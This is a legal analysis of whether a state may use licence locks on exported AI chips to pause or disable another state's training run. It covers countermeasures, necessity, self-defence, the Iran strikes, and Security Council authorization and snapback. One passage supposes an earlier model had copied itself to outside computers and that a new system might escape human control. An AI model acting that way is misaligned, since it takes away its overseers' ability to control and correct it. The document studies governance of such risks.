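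A could best defend permanently disabling the chips by arguing that a pause would not work, perhaps because B's engineers were about to remove the locks. Even so, A would mainly be preventing future training, which is not a purpose of countermeasures. A would have a stronger argument if B was still bound by a duty to make its clusters permanently inoperable, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and had missed the deadline. A could then say it was doing what B had promised. A would still have to avoid force, and B could object that the draft also let B hand over the chips intact.

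### Hospitals and other protected services

Article 50 also protects "fundamental human rights", a term that the Commission did not define. It certainly includes rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life. According to Chen and colleagues, it probably does not include internet access, so B's people would be unlikely to have a fundamental right to use a chatbot. The case would be much more serious if a hospital lost its patients' records.

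B's misconduct does not release A from its human-rights duties, since A does not owe these to B alone, as the United Nations draft commentary points out. A might argue that it has no such duties to patients in another country, because human-rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. Lawyers disagree about whether a state exercises jurisdiction over people abroad when it affects them remotely. A would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the harm to patients would also count against A under proportionality. A could avoid most of the problem by continuing to license the roughly 500 chips the hospital needs.

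A must also respect the inviolability of diplomatic archives. This could matter if B's embassies keep their files on the government's chips.

### Demands, notice and locks that act by themselves

Before taking countermeasures, A must demand that B end its breach and make reparation. It must also notify B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets a state skip the notice and the offer when it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, but it must still make the demand. Dias counts at least five governments (the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica) that would drop even the demand in urgent cyber cases. A has little need to skip it, since a demand can take any form, including a public condemnation of the breach, and A can act immediately afterwards.

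A weekly licence fits this procedure fairly well if officials decide when to stop signing. A can make its demand, announce that it will sign no more licences, and negotiate while the chips use up what they have left. The drawback is that B can keep training in the meantime. All the chips together need about 2.8 hours for a run at the draft treaty's limit, so with a full allowance of 6.8 days they could complete:

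6.8 days × 24 hours ÷ 2.8 hours ≈ 58 runs

If A had to stop a run at once, it would probably prefer a disabling command and rely on the exception for urgent cases. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group would still expect A to notify B at the same time or promptly afterwards, and would require A to try negotiation first, even in an emergency.

Automatic expiry is harder to reconcile with Article 52. Suppose the licences end on the day B leaves the treaty, or the chips halt automatically when they detect a large training run. The chips then stop before any official has established that B committed a wrong, told B what it must repair, or considered whether stopping every chip is proportionate. An advance warning in the treaty cannot serve as the required demand, because the demand has to cover the particular wrongful act and the warning was written years earlier. A could reduce the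 problem by issuing short emergency licences while officials make the demand and hold talks.

The default also causes a problem when the dispute ends, because the chips stay off until A signs new licences. Under Article 53, A must end the countermeasure as soon as B has complied. If A's regulator then takes a month to sign the licences, A cannot justify that month of shutdown as a countermeasure.

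B may be able to get the chips turned back on sooner by going to court. Article 52 requires A to suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can make binding decisions, as long as B takes part in good faith. B's breach of the treaty's training limit ceases at the latest when B leaves the treaty, so putting the dispute before a tribunal with jurisdiction would usually be enough to require suspension. The Air Services tribunal reasoned that a state loses the right to start countermeasures to the extent that a tribunal can protect its interests through interim orders. Until a tribunal can act, A can keep the chips off while the two governments negotiate.

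Some treaties do not allow countermeasures. Chen and colleagues give the World Trade Organization's system as an example. If the shutdown breaches WTO rules, A would have to rely on their security exception instead.

### The chips of State C's company

A countermeasure excuses State A only for breaching obligations it owes to State B. Disabling the cloud company's 30,000 chips would cost the company money and might reduce State C's tax revenue, but these effects do not by themselves violate C's rights. Trade restrictions often hurt businesses in other countries, and the law allows such incidental losses.

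The answer changes if A owes C a duty that the shutdown breaches. Suppose a trade agreement between A and C requires A to keep licensing chips owned by C's companies. Disabling those chips would breach the agreement, and B's secret training run would not excuse the breach. C could demand reparation and, if A refused, take countermeasures of its own against A. Any rights the companies themselves have are a separate matter.

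A can avoid much of this risk by disabling only the 30,000 chips that belong to B's government, which ran the secret training. If A also disabled the cloud company's chips, it would have to explain how doing so added to the pressure on B. The European lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group are inclined to count incidental harm to third states when judging proportionality, and the Chinese lawyers think A should favour the measures that cause the least such harm.

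### Which states may respond

Article 49 allows an "injured State" to take countermeasures. State A is likely to qualify even if the secret run did not particularly damage it. Under Article 42, every party is injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others with respect to their own continued performance. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, and a treaty limiting AI training works in much the same way, since each state holds back because the others do. A minor breach, such as submitting a register late, would probably not meet this test.

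If A is not injured, its case for taking countermeasures is much weaker. The Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures when a state breaches a duty owed to all the parties to a treaty or to the whole international community. Dias and Chen et al. both looked for an answer in governments' statements, mostly on cyber operations. By November 2024, only 10 of 33 published positions on cyber operations had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states.

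| Government | To enforce a duty owed to all | At the request of an injured state |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Poland | Allowed | No clear position |
| Costa Rica, Ireland | Allowed | Allowed |
| Estonia | No clear position | Allowed |
| Denmark | Leans towards allowing them | Does not treat this separately |
| New Zealand | No clear position | Open to them in limited circumstances |
| Britain | No clear position | Leaves the question open |
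| Canada | No clear position | Not allowed; too little state practice |
| France | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Brazil, China, Iran, Russia | Object, in statements not limited to cyberspace | No separate position |

Supporters of countermeasures by uninjured states point to practice outside cyberspace, above all the asset freezes and trade restrictions that many such states imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. But governments seldom call such measures countermeasures, and some think freezing assets is lawful even without that justification. Dias concludes that there is not yet enough evidence for a right to act in the general interest, although support is growing. A common objection, discussed in *Third-party countermeasures*, is that countermeasures favour powerful states. This objection is especially strong for chip locks, because very few states could ever hold the keys.

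The question matters most when several states share control. If four of nine key holders must refuse to sign, each one that owes B a duty to sign needs its own justification for refusing. A key holder outside the AI treaty could help A by lawful means, such as sharing intelligence, but it could not rely on A's justification to break its own promise to B.

### If A is wrong about B

Suppose A infers from a data centre's electricity use that B is conducting a secret training run, pauses all the chips for 30 days, and then learns that B was running weather forecasts. B had committed no wrong, so A had no right to take countermeasures, even if it acted in good faith. The Commission requires an actual breach, even though a passage of the Air Services award, quoted by Dias, refers to a situation that "in one State's view" violates an obligation. A state that acts on its own assessment does so at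 its own risk, and an honest mistake might at most reduce the consequences.

A would owe reparation for any breach of its own, and B could take countermeasures if A refused to pay. Reparation for the 30-day pause could include the $51 million of wasted chip life. If A had destroyed the chips, it could owe their full $3.1 billion, about 60 times as much.

### Suspending the treaty instead

A could instead try to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which applies when a party commits a material breach. Material breaches include violations of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and B's secret training run would probably qualify. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and B. Any other party may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes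 every party's position.

Validly suspending the treaty would lift any duty under it to sign B's licences, so A would need no excuse for refusing. But suspension removes only duties under that treaty. A disabling command that violates B's sovereignty would still need a separate justification, and it could be justified as a countermeasure.

The usual three months' notice also makes suspension slower than a countermeasure. Hungary tried to end the 1977 dam treaty on six days' notice in May 1992, citing Czechoslovakia's work on Variant C. The Court held that this did not end the treaty, partly because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river and so had not yet breached the treaty. A would make the same mistake if it suspended the AI treaty over B's construction of a large data centre before B had started a prohibited run. Once B has left the treaty, Article 60 is of little use to A, because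 the two states have no treaty duties left to suspend unless some survive B's exit.

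## Necessity and self-defence against dangerous AI training

State A cannot lawfully take countermeasures if State B left the AI treaty lawfully and has broken no other rule. A could still plead necessity or self-defence, neither of which requires B to have already acted unlawfully. Necessity can excuse the breach of an ordinary obligation, such as the duty to respect B's sovereignty, while self-defence can excuse the use of force.

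Suppose B lawfully withdraws from the treaty and then uses all 100,000 chips in its territory for a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The training will take about 11.7 days. A's scientists believe the run could produce a system nobody can control.

### Necessity, condition by condition

Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may plead necessity only if it meets all the conditions in the table. The leading case is the dispute over the Danube dams, in which Hungary claimed that a "state of ecological necessity" had justified stopping work in 1989. The International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law, but rejected Hungary's plea.

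| Condition | Hungary and the dams | State A and B's training run |
|---|---|---|
| The state is protecting an essential interest | Met: the natural environment is one | Met: the safety of A's population |
| A grave and imminent peril threatens it | Not met: the damage was distant and uncertain | Depends on A's evidence about this run |
| The breach is the only way to protect it | Not met: Hungary could have put gravel back into the riverbed and purified river water for Budapest | Not met if a lawful step would stop the run in time |
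| The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of another affected state or the international community | The Court did not need to decide | Easier to meet with a pause that spares essential services |
| The state did not contribute to the situation | Not met: Hungary had helped to bring it about | Doubtful if A trains similar systems |

A's own belief in the danger is not enough, because the Court held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

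The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a much easier case than B's run because the danger was visible rather than predicted. In 1967 this Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its leaking oil threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested.

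### How certain the danger must be

Experts disagree widely about the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure.

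B would argue that a one-in-ten chance is only what the Court called the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril. A has a good answer, because the Court also reasoned that a peril is a risk, as distinct from actual damage. A must therefore prove that the risk exists, not that the disaster will happen. Nobody would expect a government to wait for more certainty before acting on a 10% chance that a bomb will destroy a city tonight.

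A's main difficulty is that these estimates concern the future of AI in general, not B's training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make a model particularly dangerous. They set their limit low for that reason, so exceeding it is weak evidence of peril. Hungary had a similar problem. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after construction. The Court found the peril too uncertain without deciding which side's scientists were right.

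State A would need evidence about the system itself, such as evidence that an earlier version of State B's model had copied itself to outside computers and that B planned to let the new model design its successors with little human oversight. The experts would not have to be unanimous, because the International Law Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

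The Court equated "imminent" with immediate or near, but added that a distant peril can qualify once it is certain and inevitable. A would thus need less certainty about a run that ends in 12 days than about a data centre that B will finish in two years. Some writers consider disaster close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A court that agreed with them would still have to find that B's run would produce such a system.

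### Whether A has another way

Necessity is unavailable if A has any other lawful means of averting the danger, even a more expensive or less convenient one. A might negotiate, impose sanctions or appeal to the Security Council. It might also let the licences lapse, which is probably lawful without any excuse if A sold the chips with an openly disclosed lock and never promised renewal. If each chip had one full licence and no spare when the run began, it would stop after 6.8 days, with the run only partly done:

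6.8 days ÷ 11.7 days ≈ 58%

A disabling command would then not be the only way to stop the run. If each chip also had a full spare licence, it could work for 13.6 days, long enough to finish the run. That would strengthen A's plea, though B could ask why A had issued the spares.

A must also weigh the harm to others. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes necessity as a defence for breaching an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". B does not quite fit this description, because an uncontrollable system would endanger its people too. This helps A's case, since B would lose some training time but be protected from the same disaster. The balance would change if the shutdown also stopped a hospital's systems.

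A could also rely on necessity against State C, because the plea does not depend on anyone's misconduct. A might still have to pay for the losses. The Articles leave open when compensation is due, but Hungary accepted that it would have owed some even if its plea had succeeded. Pausing the cloud company's 30,000 chips for 30 days would waste about $15 million of chip life, which is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Once the danger had passed, A's obligations would apply again in full.

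### When A trains such systems itself

The Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real, because its own conduct had helped create the situation. Hungary had signed the dam treaty after extensive studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then suspended it three months later. According to the Commission, a state loses the plea only if its contribution was substantial rather than incidental.

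Selling B the chips would probably not count as a substantial contribution if A fitted them with locks and sold them under a treaty that limited their use. A would have a more serious problem if its own companies were also conducting runs of 10^26 operations. B could argue that it was only trying to keep up and that A had helped to start the race. A might reply that its developers take better precautions. But A would also have trouble proving the peril, since a government that believed such a run could end in extinction would be unlikely to allow one at home. A could avoid both problems by staying within the treaty's limit and letting inspectors confirm it.

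Even if A met every condition, it could not use necessity to excuse force. The Commission states that Article 25 does not cover conduct already governed by the rules on force. A would therefore need another justification to burn out B's chips.

### Self-defence and imminence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, until the Security Council takes the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and its force must be necessary and proportionate.

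Article 51, read literally, requires a state to wait until the attack begins. The United States and many other governments also accept anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces destroyed a ship in American territory because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

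Preventive self-defence goes further, because it targets a capability that another state might use in a later attack. Khachatryan (2026) writes in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that the Charter has never accommodated this doctrine. If state A fears only what state B might do with the finished model, force against the training run would be preventive.

The Security Council considered such a case after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make weapons. In Resolution 487 (1981), the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes the United States as explaining that another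 state's capacity to injure or destroy "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". A powerful AI model is also only a capacity until someone plans to attack with it.

### The strikes on Iran as a precedent

Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), their letters to the Security Council relied on anticipatory self-defence and collective self-defence (defence of another state). On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran again, with nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. These strikes would be A's best precedent if other governments had accepted them as a lawful way to stop a dangerous technology.

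The American justification for the second attack changed. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* describes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's claim that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would retaliate against American bases. In the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (April 2026), the department's legal adviser no longer relied on imminence. He argued that the strikes continued an armed conflict under way since at least June 2025.

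In a footnote closer to A's case, he argues that the "last effective opportunity" to prevent a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state obtains the weapon. A could similarly argue that its last chance to stop an uncontrollable system comes before training ends. But the footnote concerns an openly hostile state, and the legal adviser accused Iran of decades of armed attacks, whereas B has attacked nobody.

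Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) finds that international lawyers broadly agree the February attack was unlawful, but that many governments reacted more mildly. Michael Schmitt, for example, had been open to treating Israel's June 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, but shortly before the February attack he and two colleagues saw no similar justification for another operation.

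Spain and Italy denied that the attack was legal, and France criticised it. China and Russia condemned the attack, while the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the norms but was justified for global security. Germany's chancellor thought that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Canada and Australia supported the American aim of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran, but their statements, reproduced in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), contain no legal argument. On 11 March, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 2817 that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, but the resolution did not mention the original strikes.

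These reactions suggest that A might escape serious consequences for a preventive strike, but not that the strike would be lawful. Custom changes only if states believe that the law allows what they do, and governments that avoided the legal question expressed no such belief. The United States did claim to be acting lawfully, but under an existing exception. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it justifies its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule.

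### Whether an escaped AI can be an armed attack

If state B plans to use its finished model to wreck state A's power grid, B would be the attacker and the model its weapon. A could rely on anticipatory self-defence if it had evidence of the plan and the attack was imminent, but training alone would rarely prove that B had such a plan or that an attack was imminent.

The situation is different if B intends no harm but may lose control of the system, because nobody has decided to attack A. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court considered whether Iran had aimed its missiles and mines specifically at American ships, which suggests that an armed attack requires some hostile purpose. A nuclear accident that spreads fallout across a border may make a state liable, but governments do not treat it as an armed attack.

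A might rely on Buchan's argument that a state can use force without intending to. But that argument covers releasing an unpredictable system, not training one, and not every use of force is an armed attack.

Some governments claim a right to act against armed groups on the territory of a state that is unable or unwilling to stop them. If an escaped system were already attacking A from B's data centres, A could invoke this doctrine, but lawyers dispute it even when the attackers are human. Necessity would be a better excuse for stopping the chips in that case, provided that A used no force.

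Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. They were considering a race for strategic advantage, and an accidental loss of control is even further from an attack. Showing that B had broken the AI treaty would not help A either. Khachatryan notes that even breaking a ceasefire is a breach of an undertaking and does not by itself justify force.

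### Article XII of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues try to settle the matter in advance in Article XII of their draft treaty. The parties recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all, and that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. A party may take Protective Actions, including military strikes, when there is credible evidence that any state, including one outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to do so in violation of the draft's limits.

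The article requires actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly identify its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

These safeguards do not change what counts as imminent. The *Caroline* test requires an imminent armed attack, but Article XII requires only that a state be about to begin work on a system that might later cause harm. Acting on that basis is preventive self-defence, even though the draft invokes Article 51.

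The parties can agree not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions, as they do in Article XII. Whether a party can also consent in advance to a strike on itself is disputed. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. A state that never joined therefore keeps its full protection against force. B is in the same position after it leaves, unless its consent to Article XII survives its exit.

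Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Security Council's sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. The sanctions rested on the Council's own powers. The other examples show that states sometimes act against dangerous programmes, but do not establish that such action is lawful.

If almost every state joined, Article XII might in time contribute to a new customary rule. But states that had objected from the start could claim an exemption, and if the ban on force is a peremptory norm, only another peremptory norm could change it. The article might be more useful as evidence for a plea of necessity. If the United States, China and most other governments had formally agreed that superintelligence threatens everyone, B would find it harder to dismiss the danger as something only A fears.

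### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, a strategy they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) justify the idea as self-defence, arguing that states can consider a bid for total dominance through AI an act of war. They compare the sabotage to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme and expect norms to adapt.

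Under current law, the argument fails at the same point as A's, because seeking overwhelming power is not an armed attack. The threats are also a problem, since a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible measures ranging from cyberattacks to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and notes the objection that there is no clear line for when a project has become dangerous enough. The mildest cyber operations might not count as force, but the more violent measures plainly would.

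Secrecy is another obstacle to claiming self-defence. A state that relies on Article 51 must report its action to the Security Council, so it cannot also hide its role. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, write that their form of deterrence works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Also, if state A could sabotage state B's project to prevent dominance, B could sabotage A's on the same grounds.

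### Why a shutdown is easier to excuse than a strike

If a shutdown is not force, A does not need to show an armed attack and can rely on necessity, which is never available for a missile strike. A temporary pause also does less harm to B's essential interests, and A can end it if its scientists turn out to be wrong. This helps A with the balance of interests under Article 25, but A still needs just as much evidence of a grave and imminent peril.

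The lock would also weaken any case for bombing. Even if B were about to launch an armed attack with its model, A could use only the force needed to stop the attack. If a signed command would stop the chips in time, A could hardly justify destroying the data centre.

If A were mistaken, pausing B's chips would also be less dangerous than bombing its data centres. Khachatryan argues that Iran's immediate strikes on Israeli and American military targets in response to the February 2026 attack began as lawful self-defence. B could gain the same right if A bombed its data centres without a valid excuse, but it could not lawfully answer with missiles if A wrongly paused the chips without using force.

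## Authorization by the UN Security Council

State A would not need to prove necessity or self-defence if the UN Security Council ordered it to disable State B's chips. The Council can act even if B left the AI treaty lawfully and has broken no rule. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States).

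### How a resolution changes the law

The Council's enforcement powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat does not have to be unlawful or military. In 2014, for example, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In *UN Resolution 2321* (2016), on North Korea, it reaffirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is also such a threat. The Council could make a similar finding about B's AI training on weaker evidence than A would need for a plea of necessity.

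Article 41 of the United Nations Charter then allows measures that do not involve armed force, which "may include" interrupting economic relations and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". An order to stop signing licences interrupts economic relations with B. A disabling command is less clearly covered by the list, but the list only gives examples. Burning out the chips is probably force, so the Council would have to act under Article 42. In practice it does this by authorizing willing states to use "all necessary means", as it did against Iraq in 1990.

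Under Article 25, UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their obligations under other treaties. If A had promised State C to keep licensing the cloud company's 30,000 chips, its duty to carry out the Council's decision would override that promise. Article 103 does not mention customary law, though an International Law Commission study group concluded in 2006 that it should cover it. B would also struggle to rely on its sovereignty because Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

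Whether A must still keep its promise to C depends on the wording of the resolution. If the Council only "calls upon" states to withhold licences, that is a recommendation, and A must keep the promise. If the Council "authorizes" A to withhold them, A is permitted but not required to do so. Article 103 refers only to obligations, but Britain's highest court extended it to authorizations in 2007, in a case about a man whom British troops had detained in Iraq. Drafters could avoid the question by writing that states "shall" withhold licences.

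### Earlier resolutions on dangerous technology

Resolution 687, which the Council adopted in April 1991 after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, required Iraq to let inspectors destroy, remove or render harmless its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. No general rule forbade Iraq to own such missiles, so the Council can take away a capability that a state would otherwise be free to have. This is the best precedent for an order to disable chips permanently, although Iraq had just lost a war and formally accepted the terms.

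State A could not safely read permission to destroy chips into a resolution that ordered a pause. When the United States and Britain argued in 2003 that Iraq's breaches of Resolution 687 had revived the 1990 authorization to use force, most international lawyers rejected the argument.

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and told other states to stop supplying the programme. These duties rest on the UN Charter, so B could not escape similar ones by leaving the AI treaty. North Korea did not comply and has tested five more weapons since, but B's compliance would matter less, because A could disable the chips by itself.

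Resolution 1540 (2004) required every state to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It was not limited to a particular crisis and had no end date, and critics objected that 15 states were legislating for all the others. The Council could use it as a model for requiring locks on exported chips everywhere, but it is a weaker model for limiting governments' own AI programmes because it was aimed at private groups.

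### What the resolution would have to contain

A 2014 resolution on Côte d'Ivoire, reprinted in the Dutch official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen (2015), shows the usual form. The Council determined that there was a threat, invoked Chapter VII, and decided that "all States shall take the necessary measures" until a fixed date. Drafters could borrow the other clauses from the Council's resolutions on Iran, particularly *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal.

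| Clause | What it could provide | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All key holders must withhold licences for chips in B, and no state may sell B replacements or rent it computing power | North Korea: bans on supplying listed goods |
| Exemptions | The hospital keeps its 500 chips; a committee considers other civilian uses | Iran: a committee can approve certain nuclear transfers case by case |
| Duration | The order ends on a fixed date or when inspectors certify that B complies | Côte d'Ivoire: a fixed date |
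| Review | The committee reports every 90 days | Iran: the same interval |
| Companies | B and its companies cannot claim against a vendor for obeying | Iran: a clause against such claims |

Whether the order has an end date determines who benefits from the veto. If the order expires after a year unless the Council renews it, a single permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal. If it has no end date, a single permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal, even after B has complied. The Council could avoid both problems by having the order end when inspectors certify that B has complied, as long as B could not delay the order by refusing to admit them and A could not delay its end by disputing their findings.

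The Iranian clause on claims is narrower than a vendor would want. In paragraph 29 the Council "emphasizes the importance" of states blocking claims by Iran's government, by people and companies in Iran, and by those on the sanctions list, if sanctions prevented a contract from being performed. A stronger version would use "decides". It would also have to mention foreign owners such as C's cloud company, which might otherwise keep its claim.

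### Whether a court could set the order aside

The International Court of Justice came close to reviewing a Council decision in a case about the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two suspects. Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aviation crimes let it prosecute them itself, and asked the Court to protect that right. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions.

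In April 1992 the Court refused to grant interim measures because, under Article 103, Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the convention. In 1998 it held that it could hear the case, but the parties dropped the case in 2003, before the Court had ruled on whether the resolution was valid. If B sued A under a trade agreement, the Court would probably refuse to order A to restore the licences while the case continued, for the same reason.

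The Council's powers have legal limits. In 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council is bound by law, though it accepted that the Council has wide discretion to decide what threatens peace. Many lawyers think that Article 103 cannot override a peremptory norm. A temporary pause with exemptions for hospitals would probably not breach these limits. B's larger problem is that it cannot sue the Council before the International Court of Justice.

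Chip owners might have more success in domestic or European courts. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence against him. The court reviewed only the EU regulation, not the Council's resolution. If A were an EU member, B's private company might win a similar ruling over its 40,000 chips, but A would still have a duty to the UN to keep them off. The Council could reduce this risk by appointing an independent reviewer for owners' complaints, as it did for the al-Qaeda list in 2009.

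### The veto and the General Assembly

Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both have a veto. The Charter requires a state to abstain on its own dispute only when the Council is considering peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself, as well as against an ally. An order to disable chips is therefore most likely to succeed against a smaller state that no permanent member wants to protect, but the most dangerous training would probably happen elsewhere.

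*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear record that AI governance needs mechanisms to stop powerful states from shielding themselves. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

If a veto blocks action, the UN General Assembly can recommend that states withhold licences. During the Korean War, it recommended an embargo on shipments of arms and strategic goods to China and North Korea. But a recommendation does not bind states under Article 25 or override a treaty under Article 103, so it would not release A from its promise to C. A could use it as evidence that other governments considered the danger grave, which might support a plea of necessity. The Assembly could also ask the International Court for an advisory opinion on whether the shutdown was lawful.

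### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council gave that relief through Resolution 2231 and included a way to withdraw it, known as snapback. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that tracks the Council's work, describes a process with four main steps:

1. A state in the deal takes its complaint about another's "significant non-performance" to a joint commission, where the dispute procedure can last up to 35 days.
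2. If this fails, the state notifies the Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council votes on whether to continue the relief.
4. If it does not adopt a resolution to continue the relief, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

This reverses the effect of the veto. A permanent member can block the continuation of relief, but it cannot block the return of sanctions.

The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Nearly all the Council's members thought it had lost the right to trigger snapback, according to a memo published by Just Security (2020). The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the resolution does not address whether a state that stops carrying out the deal keeps that right.

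Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, citing a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), a resolution to continue the relief got only four votes, as did a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 20 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

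Russia had already argued in Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 11 August 2025* that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, and that they could not enforce a deal they had broken by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. It also warned that the Council would be imposing indefinite sanctions for the first time.

The last claim is wrong, since the Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date. The argument about procedure also seems weak, because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 only "encourages" states to use the deal's procedures, and the time limit in paragraph 11 starts when a participant gives notice of what it "believes" is a serious failure to carry out the deal. The argument about the Europeans' own breaches is stronger, but the resolution does not require a state to have complied with the deal before giving notice. No court has ruled on any of these points.

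Russia and China treat the sanctions on Iran as void, while most other Council members treat them as binding. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the two countries have blocked the work of the restored sanctions committee, which decides by consensus. The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for all the Council's committees for a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). The United States accuses Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 despite the sanctions, according to VOA, the American government broadcaster.

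On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the UN sanctions on Iran (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Without the extension the panel lost its mandate, but the sanctions have no end date and remain in force for the states that accept them. Two weeks later Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States has since proposed a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

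### A snapback clause for an AI treaty

When an AI treaty took effect, the Council could adopt a resolution endorsing it and ordering key holders to withhold licences from any state that exceeded the training limit. The order would take effect only when a party gave notice of a violation. If the resolution expressly covered former parties, B would remain bound by it after leaving the treaty. This would be safer for A than relying on B's consent, which B might claim to have withdrawn.

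The Iranian timetable would be much too slow. The two stages can take 65 days, and B's 100,000 chips need about 11.7 days for a run of 10^26 operations:

(35 + 30) days ÷ 11.7 days per run ≈ 5.6 runs

A six-day time limit would fit within a weekly licence. The resolution should state whether a party that has left or broken the treaty can give notice, and whether it must try the dispute procedure first. The monitors' mandate should last as long as the order, so that no permanent member can end the mandate by vetoing a renewal.

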